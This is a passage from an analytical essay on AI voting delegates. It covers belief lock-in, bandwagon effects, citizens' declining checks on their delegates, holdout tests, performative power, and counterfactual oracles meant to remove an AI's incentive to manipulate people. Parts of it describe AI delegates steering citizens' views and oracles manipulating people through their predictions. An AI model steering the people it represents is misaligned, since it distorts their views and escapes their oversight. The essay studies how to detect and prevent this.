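Below the threshold, the recycled confidence shrinks on every round trip and beliefs approach the truth. Above it, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while measurements add only a fixed amount each time. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and everyone's belief stops changing.

With N = 101 there are 100 people, so the product of the two trust terms only has to be 0.01 to reach the threshold. The table shows what one unit of recycled confidence becomes after ten round trips.

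| λ₁ and λ₂ | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Confidence after ten round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 each | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.11 each | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.20 each | 4.00 | over 1,000,000 |

With a million people, trust terms just above 0.001 would be enough for lock-in. This assumes the AI adds up everyone's confidence as if each person had separate evidence. If it treated the average user's belief as one person's worth of evidence, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If a delegate learned only from Marta, lock-in would require λ₁λ₂ above 1, so in this model the danger comes mostly from pooling many people's beliefs.

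Qiu and colleagues' theorem makes sense only for the overall belief, which includes what the AI has passed on. Their proof is about that belief, but they state the theorem for the private estimate. It can't be true of the private estimate, which averages independent measurements and so approaches the truth whatever the AI does.

Even above the threshold, the theorem allows the overall belief to settle very close to the truth, though it has no chance of settling exactly on it. With N = 101, both trust terms at 0.11 and no beliefs at the start, the model's equations give a typical final error of about 3% of the error in a single measurement, because a hundred people's early errors mostly cancel out. The greater loss is that the group can no longer learn. If a new bus line later changed how road charges affect traffic, people would go on measuring the change, but their overall beliefs would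 hardly respond.

### Simulated agents and real conversations

In a simulation by Qiu and colleagues, 100 AI agents held opinions on four contested topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, every agent consulted an AI authority that had seen the group's opinions, then updated its own opinions. On every topic, opinions eventually gathered near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9.

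The instructions may explain some of this, because they described the authority as an expert, limited each opinion to ten words, and required agents to take an unambiguous stance instead of calling the issue complex. AI agents are also poor substitutes for people in this kind of test. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 UK adults who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models took neutral positions too often, and changed their views more often than people did but by smaller amounts.

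On a platform like Habermolt, agents also read one another's statements. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) tested agents that read posts ranked by other agents' votes. The tested agents' wording became more alike, but minority views didn't decline consistently across models. Similar wording is therefore an unreliable sign that dissent has disappeared.

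Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They were most interested in concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

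The diversity of these value-laden concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the heaviest users and controlled for other differences, all six tests pointed to lower diversity after updates. Only two were statistically significant, and the test using the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

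Even a clear drop at an update would have several possible explanations. A new version may be better at some tasks and so change what people use it for, whether or not its developer trained it on users' conversations. The measure also covers the topics people bring up rather than their positions on them, and two people who both ask about abortion can hold opposite views. The WildChat results therefore seem like weak evidence that opinions are converging.

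Spiro looked for a more direct effect on beliefs, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what AI models would later predict, but movement towards the correct answer accounted for this. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters. The result therefore gives little reason to expect that somebody reading a briefing on an unfamiliar bill would be as independent of AI models.

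### How a small bias grows

Experiments have traced a bias from people to an AI and then to other people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

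New participants then judged further groups of faces, seeing the AI's answer after giving their own. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% before they used the AI to 56.3% while they used it, and reached 61.4% in the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's response to that group, so they had learned the bias rather than copied it. When people saw other people's answers instead, the bias didn't grow. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did.

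The AI exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. A system with no other information is right most often if it always gives the more common answer. Delegates with little information about their citizens could do the same. If 53% of people like Marta support road charges, the best single guess for each of them is yes, and the delegates would report unanimous support. Adding up the probabilities without first rounding each one to a yes or no, which Fulay and colleagues offer as an option for shareholder votes, would give 53%.

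Glickman and Sharot also found that working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points in a task about the direction of moving dots. A biased algorithm influenced people just as strongly, but they thought it had influenced them less. Both tasks have right answers, and people's views on road charges may be harder to shift than their impressions of faces. On the other hand, participants had no reason to think the AI knew them personally.

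Mixed groups of people and AI agents may keep more variety than AI-only groups. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites two follow-ups from 2026. In one, AI-only groups lost diversity when revising stories, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better. The other found preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed groups. A delegate system in which citizens rarely take part would be closer to the AI-only groups.

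### Publishing the delegates' predictions

Delegates can also influence citizens by announcing the predicted support for a bill. If Hidalgo's system announced that 70% of citizens would vote yes, Marta would learn something about other citizens as well as herself. A shift towards the more popular side is called a bandwagon effect, and a shift towards the less popular side is called an underdog effect.

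The closest experiment tested support for policies rather than candidates. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for three policies in a referendum. They then showed each person randomly chosen figures for public support, from 20% to 80%, and asked again. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% increased people's own support by about 8 points on average. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade agreements, the only policy for which it was statistically significant on its own. Opinion on free trade didn't split neatly by party, and many people had started near the middle. People with strong views moved least.

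An effect of 8 points over a range of 60 means that support moves about 0.14 points for each point of change in the figure people see, a much weaker pull than the 0.35 for joke ratings. In the earlier model of a citizen with a baseline view, a published figure that was always 10 points too high would raise real support by about 1.6 points, or by 2.9 points with the larger free trade effect. A shift of that size could decide a close vote, but it wouldn't make a population unanimous. The calculation assumes that people react to repeated figures as they did to one figure in a survey, which nobody has shown.

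Other studies found bandwagon effects. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, showing participants a poll increased votes for the most popular option by 7% on average. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found that voters were more likely to support a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls. A system that published monthly changes in predicted support might therefore influence people more than one that published only the latest level of support.

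But some voters switch to a party that is trailing. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,007 voters through Poland's 2019 parliamentary election. Those who knew less about politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, while those more concerned with equality were more likely to switch to a trailing one. Simulated elections in the United States and the European Union supported both explanations.

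Lammers and colleagues also describe two natural experiments with opposite results. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical faults delayed some voting until after officials had announced the first results, and the leading side gained. In India, where bans on publishing polls began at different times in different states, trailing parties did better when polls were available.

Bandwagon effects seem more likely for most of what delegates handle, because few citizens know much about a typical bill. Voters may also sympathize with a struggling party, but probably not with a bill on parking fees. A stable total doesn't prove that publication had no influence, since shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. Asking people may not reveal the influence either. In two panel surveys with 1,001 people, *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?* (2025) found that respondents underestimated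 a poll's effect on them when it had weakened their earlier attitude. Given the 1954 results on forecasts that come true, a match between the published figure and the later vote wouldn't show whether publication had influence.

### Keeping opinions varied

Citizens could use delegates built on different models. When Begin and colleagues mixed two model families, the error correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.40, and ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4. This benefit may shrink as models improve, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors. On Habermolt, opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere were no more varied than the others.

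Begin and colleagues also gave copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without making the market less accurate. But a delegate can't play the sceptic for a citizen who isn't one, so the variety has to come from the citizens' own views. Topic interviews are the obvious way to capture those views, and they were associated with more varied opinions on Habermolt. Park and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that detailed personal data can override a model's defaults.

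Keeping each delegate's learning separate might help too. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated language use and found that diversity fell most when everyone's writing fed back into one shared model, while personalised models preserved the most diversity. Qiu and colleagues object that personalising an AI only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both can be right, because separate delegates could keep Marta and her neighbour different from each other while still pulling each away from what they would otherwise have thought.

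The way a system reports results to citizens may also narrow their opinions. Habermolt returns one consensus statement, whereas the online platform Polis groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements and shows where they disagree. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a single statement, with two AI models as judges. Habermolt's own method represented the agents best, but its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being concrete enough to act on. A statement that stays close to everyone's view tends to be generic, and citizens who read it as a summary of what people like them think could come to hold more generic views themselves.

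A map of disagreement would at least let a citizen see that others share her position. No experiment seems to have tested whether reading such a map keeps people's views more varied than reading a consensus statement does. The evidence for withholding predicted totals until after a vote is better, because the poll experiments show that seeing them can influence people. But withholding the totals would also prevent anyone from using them to spot a shared error before the vote.

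## What happens when citizens stop correcting their delegates

Citizens could also catch shared errors by correcting their own delegates vote by vote, but that takes the attention a delegate is meant to save. Checking every vote might take Marta almost as much attention as voting herself. If she checks none, her delegate has to keep guessing from what she told it at the start. It also learns slowly, and in the two-equation model, slower learning let more of the delegate's first error become her own view.

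### Why checking declines

Suppose it takes Marta five minutes to check a vote properly. If her delegate is wrong one time in five, she finds an error for every 25 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong one time in fifty, each error takes her more than four hours to find. It is therefore reasonable for her to check less as the delegate gets better.

In a hypothetical case, a citizen judges her AI delegate's reliability by its early votes, which are mostly about issues they have discussed. It gets these right, so she stops checking and correcting it. A year later it is voting on bills that have little to do with anything she told it, and it still relies on answers she gave before she changed jobs and stopped driving. It has to infer more and more of her views, and its accuracy has probably fallen, but nothing has happened to make her suspicious.

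Psychologists call it complacency when someone monitoring an automated system checks it too rarely and misses failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a scale for measuring the tendency, reviews earlier research and reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment it covers, people noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that people can't watch for rare failures effectively for hours on end. That matters less for Marta, who only has to read a short notice now and then, but the effect of reliability seems more relevant to her.

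Some people hardly check from the start. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of the 63 people who briefly tried an AI system for reviewing scientific literature said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times as they became used to AI. Their use of it for difficult problems rose from 50% to 74%, while their confidence in checking the results fell from 85.7% to 68.1%.

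Other people's habits could make this worse. In a simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), the rate of checking fell from 29% to under 1% when simulated users were influenced by how much others relied on the AI. The model isn't fitted to real behavior, so the size of the drop means little.

The best evidence that people who give an agent more freedom are not simply complacent comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

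Marta could do the same if she could see when something had gone wrong. A programmer finds out when the code doesn't run, but Marta would have no comparable sign that her delegate had voted wrongly on parking fees. The experienced programmers are also the ones who kept using the product, so they may already have been more attentive than average.

### Corrections on Habermolt

Habermolt lets users edit everything their agents write, but Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform had ever revised one. 82% of all opinions had never changed. Agents presumably changed some of the other 18% themselves, since an agent can update an opinion during its periodic check-in, called a heartbeat.

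Some users may have read the opinions and been satisfied, so a low revision rate doesn't prove that the opinions were wrong. Low and Duys also suggest that nobody bothers to check an agent when the outcome of a deliberation won't change anything. If so, people would correct a delegate more often when its vote counted. That seems plausible for a vote on abortion, but less so for the hundreds of minor bills that delegates are meant to handle. Low and Duys had treated revision as an afterthought, but came to think that getting people to return was at least as hard as representing them.

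The few corrections that users explained give some idea of what agents get wrong. Low and colleagues examined 15 critiques, about half of which followed an email asking users to review actions with a high risk of misrepresentation. Users often toned down claims that were too strong, such as by changing AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Such corrections are to be expected, since the platform forbids agents to hedge. Other users added a position the agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. The critiques came from 12 exchanges between a user and an agent, and in three of these the user gave up without saving a new version. In one, the agent conceded a point about Soviet central planning but kept the conclusion the user had objected to.

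A delegate that only votes would rarely receive corrections about how strongly a citizen holds a view. If Marta mildly supports road charges and her delegate records her as a passionate supporter, its yes vote is still correct, so she has no reason to object. The exaggeration stays in the record and affects later predictions.

A correction can also create a lot of work, especially when the agent has been active, because changing its memory doesn't change the opinions it has already given. If Marta's agent has wrongly recorded that she drives everywhere and has already joined 30 deliberations on transport, she has to find and edit its opinions in each one herself. Low and colleagues suggest splitting the memory into separate entries and recording which contributions each entry influenced, so that a correction could reach all of them, though this would help only users who make corrections.

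### Counting silence as consent

Suppose 1,000 citizens split evenly on road charges, but their delegates vote yes for 600 of them. The delegates have misrepresented 150 people, of whom 125 oppose the charges and 25 support them. Fifteen of the 150 people misrepresented object, and the operator treats everyone else's silence as consent. It therefore records an error rate of 1.5%, when the true rate is 15%.

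Correcting those 15 votes barely changes the result. If people on both sides object at the same rate, the number of yes votes falls from 600 to about 590. The operator also records the other 985 votes as correct, although 135 of them are wrong. A model retrained on this record would estimate that about 59% of these citizens support the charges, and would repeat much of the original error in the next vote.

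The measured error is the true error multiplied by the share of misrepresented citizens who object, so delegates can appear to improve just because fewer of them object. If the true error rises from 15% to 20% while the share who object falls from 10% to 5%, the measured error drops from 1.5% to 1%.

Fewer corrections can also mean that the agent has really improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per coding session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over a few months, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic could compare the two figures because it measured success separately, but the operator of a delegate service that counts only objections has no such measure.

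Ignoring the silent citizens doesn't solve the problem either, because the measured error rate then depends on how many correctly represented citizens respond. If 200 of them tap "agree" and 15 misrepresented citizens object, the error rate among those who respond is 7%. If only 50 tap "agree", it is 23%. The operator could estimate how often people object to wrong votes by deliberately showing some citizens wrong votes, but the Swedish choice blindness experiments suggest that this might change those citizens' views.

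### Who drops out first

The citizens whom a delegate serves worst have the most to correct, but they also have the best reason to give up on it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on data from the users who remain. In their model, the size of each group changes by a simple rule:

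next number of users = current number × share who stay + newcomers

As the error for a group rises, a smaller share of its members stay. The group then supplies less data, so retraining favours the other groups and the error for this group rises further.

This can happen even if the model is equally accurate for everyone at first. Suppose half the users hold views at +1 on some scale and half at −1, and the model has to make the same prediction for all of them. A prediction of 0 is equally wrong for both halves. But if one group becomes slightly larger by chance, retraining moves the prediction towards that group's view, and more users in the other group leave. Under one retention rule that Hashimoto and colleagues consider, the difference in size initially grows by about 10% a round.

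They also ran an experiment on autocomplete with 1,000 online workers. Each worker copied tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English, with suggestions from a model trained on a mixture of the two. Afterwards, the workers said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the groups would change over time, but they didn't observe whether anyone stopped using the system.

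As a remedy, they trained the model to give more weight to the examples it predicted worst. This raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%, with slightly lower figures for Standard American English. The method doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. But it can't easily distinguish a neglected minority from bad data, so a delegate service that used it might give extra weight to people who tap at random.

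Evidence of people actually leaving comes from a commercial music service. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that close to half of the listeners who mostly played less popular music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. They may have left for reasons other than poor recommendations, but those who left also tended to click on items further down their recommendations, which suggests the service was ranking music badly for them.

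In the mathematical model that accompanies this finding, one group leaves completely once the other exceeds a certain share of users. That share was 35% in the main simulation, so one group left even when the two started at equal size. A group can evidently lose out without being a minority if its data give the system a weaker signal. In another simulation, both groups used the service more at first, before one began to leave. Shashidhar and colleagues suggest making error rates equal across groups, and found that this reduced the problem.

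This should affect delegates less than it affects an autocomplete system that offers everyone the same suggestions, because each citizen has a separate description. But delegates that share a model can still interpret some people's descriptions better than others', as the models in the Brazilian experiment did.

A delegate service can also look more accurate when the citizens it serves worst leave, as with Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out the same effect in Hashimoto and colleagues' model. If delegates are right for 90% of 800 citizens and 60% of another 200, their overall accuracy is 84%. If half of the smaller group leaves and accuracy for the 100 who remain in that group falls to 55%, overall accuracy rises to 86%.

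Competition may help the people who leave. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models several services that each retrain on their own users, while users move towards whichever service predicts them best. Each group eventually settles with a single service, and predictions are better overall than when one service covers everybody. With delegates, this could mean one provider for conservatives and another for liberals, so each group would share its provider's errors. The model assumes that a service doesn't change its users' views.

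If a citizen stops responding without closing their account, their AI delegate can go on voting from old answers, whereas a listener who leaves a music service stops appearing in its data. Organisations that let members delegate votes to other people have a similar problem, because a delegation usually stays in force until the member withdraws it. With AI delegates, recorded turnout could be 100% even if most citizens had lost interest years ago.

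### Expiry dates, questions and reminders

Hidalgo asks whether people's stated preferences should expire and how often a system should ask users for input, but leaves both questions open. The right expiry date depends on how quickly people change their minds and how accurately the delegate could guess their views without the old answers. If 2% of citizens change their view on an issue each month and nobody changes back, the old answers are still right for 70% of citizens after about 17 months. If the delegate could guess correctly only 70% of the time without those answers, deleting them any sooner would make it less accurate. If 5% change their minds each month, the answers stay useful for about seven months.

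A delegate could instead abstain once a citizen's answer expired. That would stop it from voting on a view she no longer holds, but people who renewed their answers would then have more influence. They would probably be the people who already follow politics, and reaching everyone else is one of the main reasons for having delegates.

A delegate that asks the citizen only when it is unsure takes less of their time. Anthropic's coding agent asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, so a model can to some extent detect when it needs help. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still not stop at the right moments. Suppose the delegates in the road-charge example are unsure about 200 citizens, including 60 of the 150 they would misrepresent. If all 200 answer, errors fall from 150 to 90. The rule can't catch the remaining 90 because the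 delegates are confident in those cases and don't ask.

The timing of the delegate's guess also matters. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers if they had to work on the task before seeing them, although this took more effort. A delegate that asked Marta for her view before showing its guess would get better data and avoid anchoring her. However, *Usable Is Not Enough* notes that people rate such designs as less useful than ones that let them act quickly. If delegates compete for users, one that asks for their views first could lose them to one that lets them approve its guess with a button.

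Review emails require the least effort, and Habermolt's experience suggests that they prompt some corrections. But the weekly email features only one action, so if an agent takes 20 actions a week, the user never sees most of them. More frequent emails would cover more actions, though people might start deleting them unread. Corrections made in response to the emails are also a poor measure of accuracy, because the platform selects the actions it rates riskiest and only some users reply.

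### Random re-interviews

To find out how accurate its delegates are, an operator could interview a random sample of citizens regardless of how confident the delegates were or whether anyone had complained. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few reliable answers like these with a much larger number of predictions. For a vote, the method estimates real support as

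delegates' yes share − average of (delegate's vote − citizen's own answer) among those interviewed

where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Survey statisticians have long known this simple case as the difference estimator.

Suppose a city of a million people has the same proportions as the road-charge example. Delegates vote yes for 60% of citizens, and the operator interviews 500 citizens at random. Of those, about 12.5% oppose the charges although their delegates voted yes, and 2.5% support them although their delegates voted no. Support among the citizens interviewed is therefore 10 points lower than among their delegates, so the operator lowers the estimate of citywide support from 60% to 50%.

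The precision of this estimate depends on how much the gap varies from person to person. The gap is 1 for 12.5% of people, −1 for 2.5%, and 0 for everyone else, so its variance is 0.15 − 0.10² = 0.14. With 500 interviews, the standard error is √(0.14/500), or about 1.7 percentage points. A poll of the same 500 people that ignored the delegates would have a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. Such a poll would need about 890 interviews to be as precise as the corrected estimate.

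The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 53%, so the operator still can't tell whether a majority supports the charges, but it does learn that the delegates' apparently comfortable majority is mostly an error. The operator could not have learned this by counting citizens who stayed silent, however many it counted.

If the delegates are inaccurate enough, using their votes can make the estimate less precise. With the same 10-point bias but 30% of citizens misrepresented, the standard error would be 2.4 points, larger than the plain poll's. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the predictions according to their quality. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to surveys that language models answer in people's place.

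An operator would also want to train its delegates on the new interviews. But a model usually fits its training data better than other data, so checking it on the same interviews would make the gap look too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) avoids this by training on part of the data and measuring the gap on the rest, then rotating the parts. This uses a limited number of interviews better than permanently setting some aside.

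The greatest practical difficulty is probably getting people to take part. If misrepresented citizens are only half as likely as others to accept an interview, perhaps because they have given up on the system, the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.4 and the corrected estimate is 54.6%. Interviewing more people in the same way wouldn't help. The operator would have to pay people, visit them, or make taking part a civic duty like jury service, which would be expensive and use some of the time delegates are supposed to save.

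Even a perfect sample can correct only the total. The 500 interviews show that delegates cast too many yes votes, but not which of the other 999,500 citizens they misrepresented. Suppose the operator of the 1,000-person system switched 100 randomly chosen yes votes to no. The total would then be right, but about 79 of the changes would make a correct vote wrong and only 21 would fix an error. The number of misrepresented citizens would rise from 150 to about 208. The correction is useful when the total is only advice to a parliament, but it doesn't make Marta's delegate represent her any better. Estimates for smaller groups are also much less precise. If only 50 of those interviewed belong to a group, the standard error for that group is about 5 points, assuming delegates make similar errors there.

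Re-interviews also cannot recover views that delegates have already changed. Suppose 45% of citizens supported road charges before the briefings, which then persuaded another 5%. The interviews would put support at 50%, matching the delegates' votes, because the persuaded citizens now sincerely support the charges. The operator would need a holdout group that received no briefings to detect the shift.

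## How to separate what a delegate tells from what it learns

An edit on Habermolt may correct the agent's mistake or record a change in the user's view, and the platform can't distinguish the two. Low and colleagues note that even when the user's view has changed, the cause could be the deliberation, something outside the platform or the passage of time.

Each case needs a different response. If Marta's delegate misunderstood her in the first interview, its earlier votes may be wrong too, and it should treat its other inferences from that interview as less reliable. If she changed her mind on her own, the old entry was right at the time, and the delegate only needs to add a new one. If the delegate changed her mind, the new entry is accurate, but counting it as a successful correction would hide the delegate's influence.

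### What a log can show

Suppose the delegate has recorded Marta as an opponent of road charges. On Monday it sends her a briefing, and on Tuesday she changes the entry to "support". She may have supported the charges all along, the briefing may have persuaded her, or a talk with her sister on Monday night may have changed her mind. In all three cases, the log contains the same two lines, one for the briefing and one for the changed entry.

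Logs from a million citizens have the same problem, because a delegate uses its information about each person to choose which messages to send them. If it sends arguments about clean air to people who care about it, and they then support the charges, the reason could be either their values or the arguments.

Past data are sometimes enough to estimate how a model's predictions affect outcomes. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a developer has to store each prediction with the description of the person and the outcome. It can then estimate the effect if the model made its predictions partly at random, had only a few possible outputs, or varied its predictions from person to person in a sufficiently complicated way. These guarantees fail for a model whose predictions vary smoothly with the description and involve no randomness.

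If a delegate tells citizens only "you would vote yes" or "you would vote no", people it rates 49% and 51% likely to support road charges receive opposite messages even though they are almost alike. If their later votes differ sharply, the messages are the likely cause. But this comparison measures the effect only on people near the 50% cutoff, who may be unusually easy to sway.

### Four things to record

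An operator that wants to know more has to start before sending anything, by recording Marta's view and how sure she is of it. The operator has to accept "I don't know" as an answer, or the delegate will guess her view. Asking can influence her, so the operator could skip this question for a few randomly chosen citizens and see whether their later answers differ from everyone else's.

The operator then needs a log of everything Marta receives about the bill, including the delegate's questions and any predicted vote or published total she saw. The log also needs to include the version of the model that wrote the briefing, since an ordinary update can make a model more persuasive.

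When a citizen's view changes, her delegate can ask her why, as Low and colleagues suggest. Besides "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind", she should be able to answer that she read or heard something, and say where. Her answer would help the delegate correct its record of her views, but it would be a poor measure of what influenced her, because people often don't notice what changed their minds.

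Finally, the operator needs a holdout group. Suppose it interviews 4,000 citizens about road charges, and half support the charges. It then briefs 2,000 of the 4,000, chosen by lottery, keeps the rest as the holdout group, and asks everyone again.

| | Briefed | Not briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the charges at first | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changed from no to yes | 190 | 110 |
| Changed from yes to no | 110 | 110 |
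| Supported the charges afterwards | 1,080 (54%) | 1,000 (50%) |

The difference is 4 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/2,000 + 0.50 × 0.50/2,000), or about 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 7 points. The briefing almost certainly had some effect, but the test is too imprecise to show whether it was trivial or large enough to decide most close votes. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one point would take about 19,000 people in each group.

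The operator can narrow the interval to about 2 to 6 points by using the earlier answers to compare how much each person changed, instead of comparing only the final totals. This works because most of the variation between people was there from the start.

In the briefed group, 190 people switched to yes, but about 110 would probably have done so anyway. If the briefing turned nobody against the charges, it caused roughly 80 of the 190 switches, or 42%. The operator can't tell from the data which 80, so if Marta is one of the 190, it can say only that there is about a 42% chance that the briefing caused her switch.

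Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, so the operator should also compare how well each group's views match the predictions the delegates recorded beforehand.

The operator should compare everyone it sent a briefing with everyone it didn't, even though many citizens won't open theirs. People who open political briefings differ from people who don't, so dropping those who don't would leave two groups that were no longer chosen by lottery alone. If only half of the briefed group opened the briefing, and an unopened briefing has no effect, an average difference of 4 points between the groups means an effect of 8 points on those who opened it. The operator could also withhold the predicted vote and the briefing separately, giving four groups, to see which of the two influences people.

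### When the holdout group hears anyway

Marta gets the briefing and her neighbour doesn't, but they talk, so the briefing can affect both of them. Statisticians call this spillover or interference. Suppose support would have been 48% if nobody had received a briefing. Conversations with briefed citizens raise support in the holdout group to 50%, while support in the briefed group reaches 54%. The test would then measure an effect of 4 points when the full effect is 6.

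The operator can reduce spillover between the groups by assigning whole towns by lot, so that most of a person's neighbours are in the same group. This makes the test much less precise, because people in the same town tend to have similar views. With 20 towns of 100 people in each group, even a slight similarity (a correlation of 0.02 between residents of the same town) would widen the interval to about −1 to 9 points.

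A delegate's influence can also carry over from one bill to the next. If Marta is in the holdout group for parking fees but read last month's briefing on road charges, her answer isn't free of the delegate's influence. The test still measures what the parking briefing added, but not the effect of hearing from a delegate for years. To measure that effect, some citizens would have to go without the delegate's messages on every subject for a long time.

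### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give a general definition of what a holdout test measures. A firm's performative power is how far it could change people's behavior by changing its algorithm:

P = the largest value, over all possible actions f, of the average expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is person u's current data, such as 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f. For a delegate, f might be to stop sending briefings. The average is over everyone who uses the service.

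A holdout test measures the effect of only one action, so it gives a lower limit on the operator's power. In the example that limit is about 0.04. The action's full effect may be larger, because the definition counts people moved in either direction, while the 4-point difference subtracts those moved to no from those moved to yes. A more slanted briefing might also have a larger effect. The test therefore can't prove that an operator has little power or that it has abused the power it has.

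Hardt and colleagues show that a firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering. In their economic model, personalisation increases a firm's performative power, and two firms offering perfectly interchangeable services have no such power. The result about interchangeable services is hard to apply to delegates because the model assumes that people deliberately change their data to get a better decision.

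Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt tested the idea on search engines in *An engine not a camera* (2024). They wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results page each time a participant searched, and collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 people over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%. When the page also showed advertisements or shopping boxes above the results, its clicks fell by 66%.

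The researchers did this without access to Google's algorithm. Outsiders could test delegates in a similar way, with an app that hides or delays some of a volunteer's briefings. But the search experiment was precise because it treated each search as a separate trial, which assumes that one altered page doesn't affect how somebody uses the next. That assumption would often fail with a delegate, so 80 volunteers would be far too few. Researchers can also record clicks immediately, but they would have to ask citizens for their views.

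A briefing's effect on a whole vote also depends on the share of voters it reaches. If 30% of voters use one company's delegates and a briefing shifts their support by 4 points, the overall result shifts by 1.2 points.

### Learning only from uninformed citizens

These tests detect influence after it has happened. A developer can also train a delegate so that influencing citizens doesn't improve its score. The idea comes from work on oracles, hypothetical AI systems that can only answer questions but might manipulate people through their answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The system occasionally hides an answer at random, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle automatically. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its prediction.

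They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a prediction was public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. A public prediction for that company would come true only if it was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones.

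The operator could withhold messages about a bill from a random 5% of citizens, ask for their views, and train the delegate's predictions on those answers alone. In the version of the road-charge example where a briefing adds 5 points to support, ordinary retraining settled at a forecast of 70%. Training only on citizens who received no messages would give 60%, the true baseline.

It helps to draw the difference as a chain of causes. In ordinary training, the chain is:

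message → citizen's view → citizen's answer → delegate's score

A system has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the counterfactual oracle with two copies of the world. In the actual one, the message still affects the citizen's view, but the arrows stop there. The score comes from the other copy, in which nobody reads the message:

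message → citizen's view

uninformed citizen's view → uninformed citizen's answer → delegate's score

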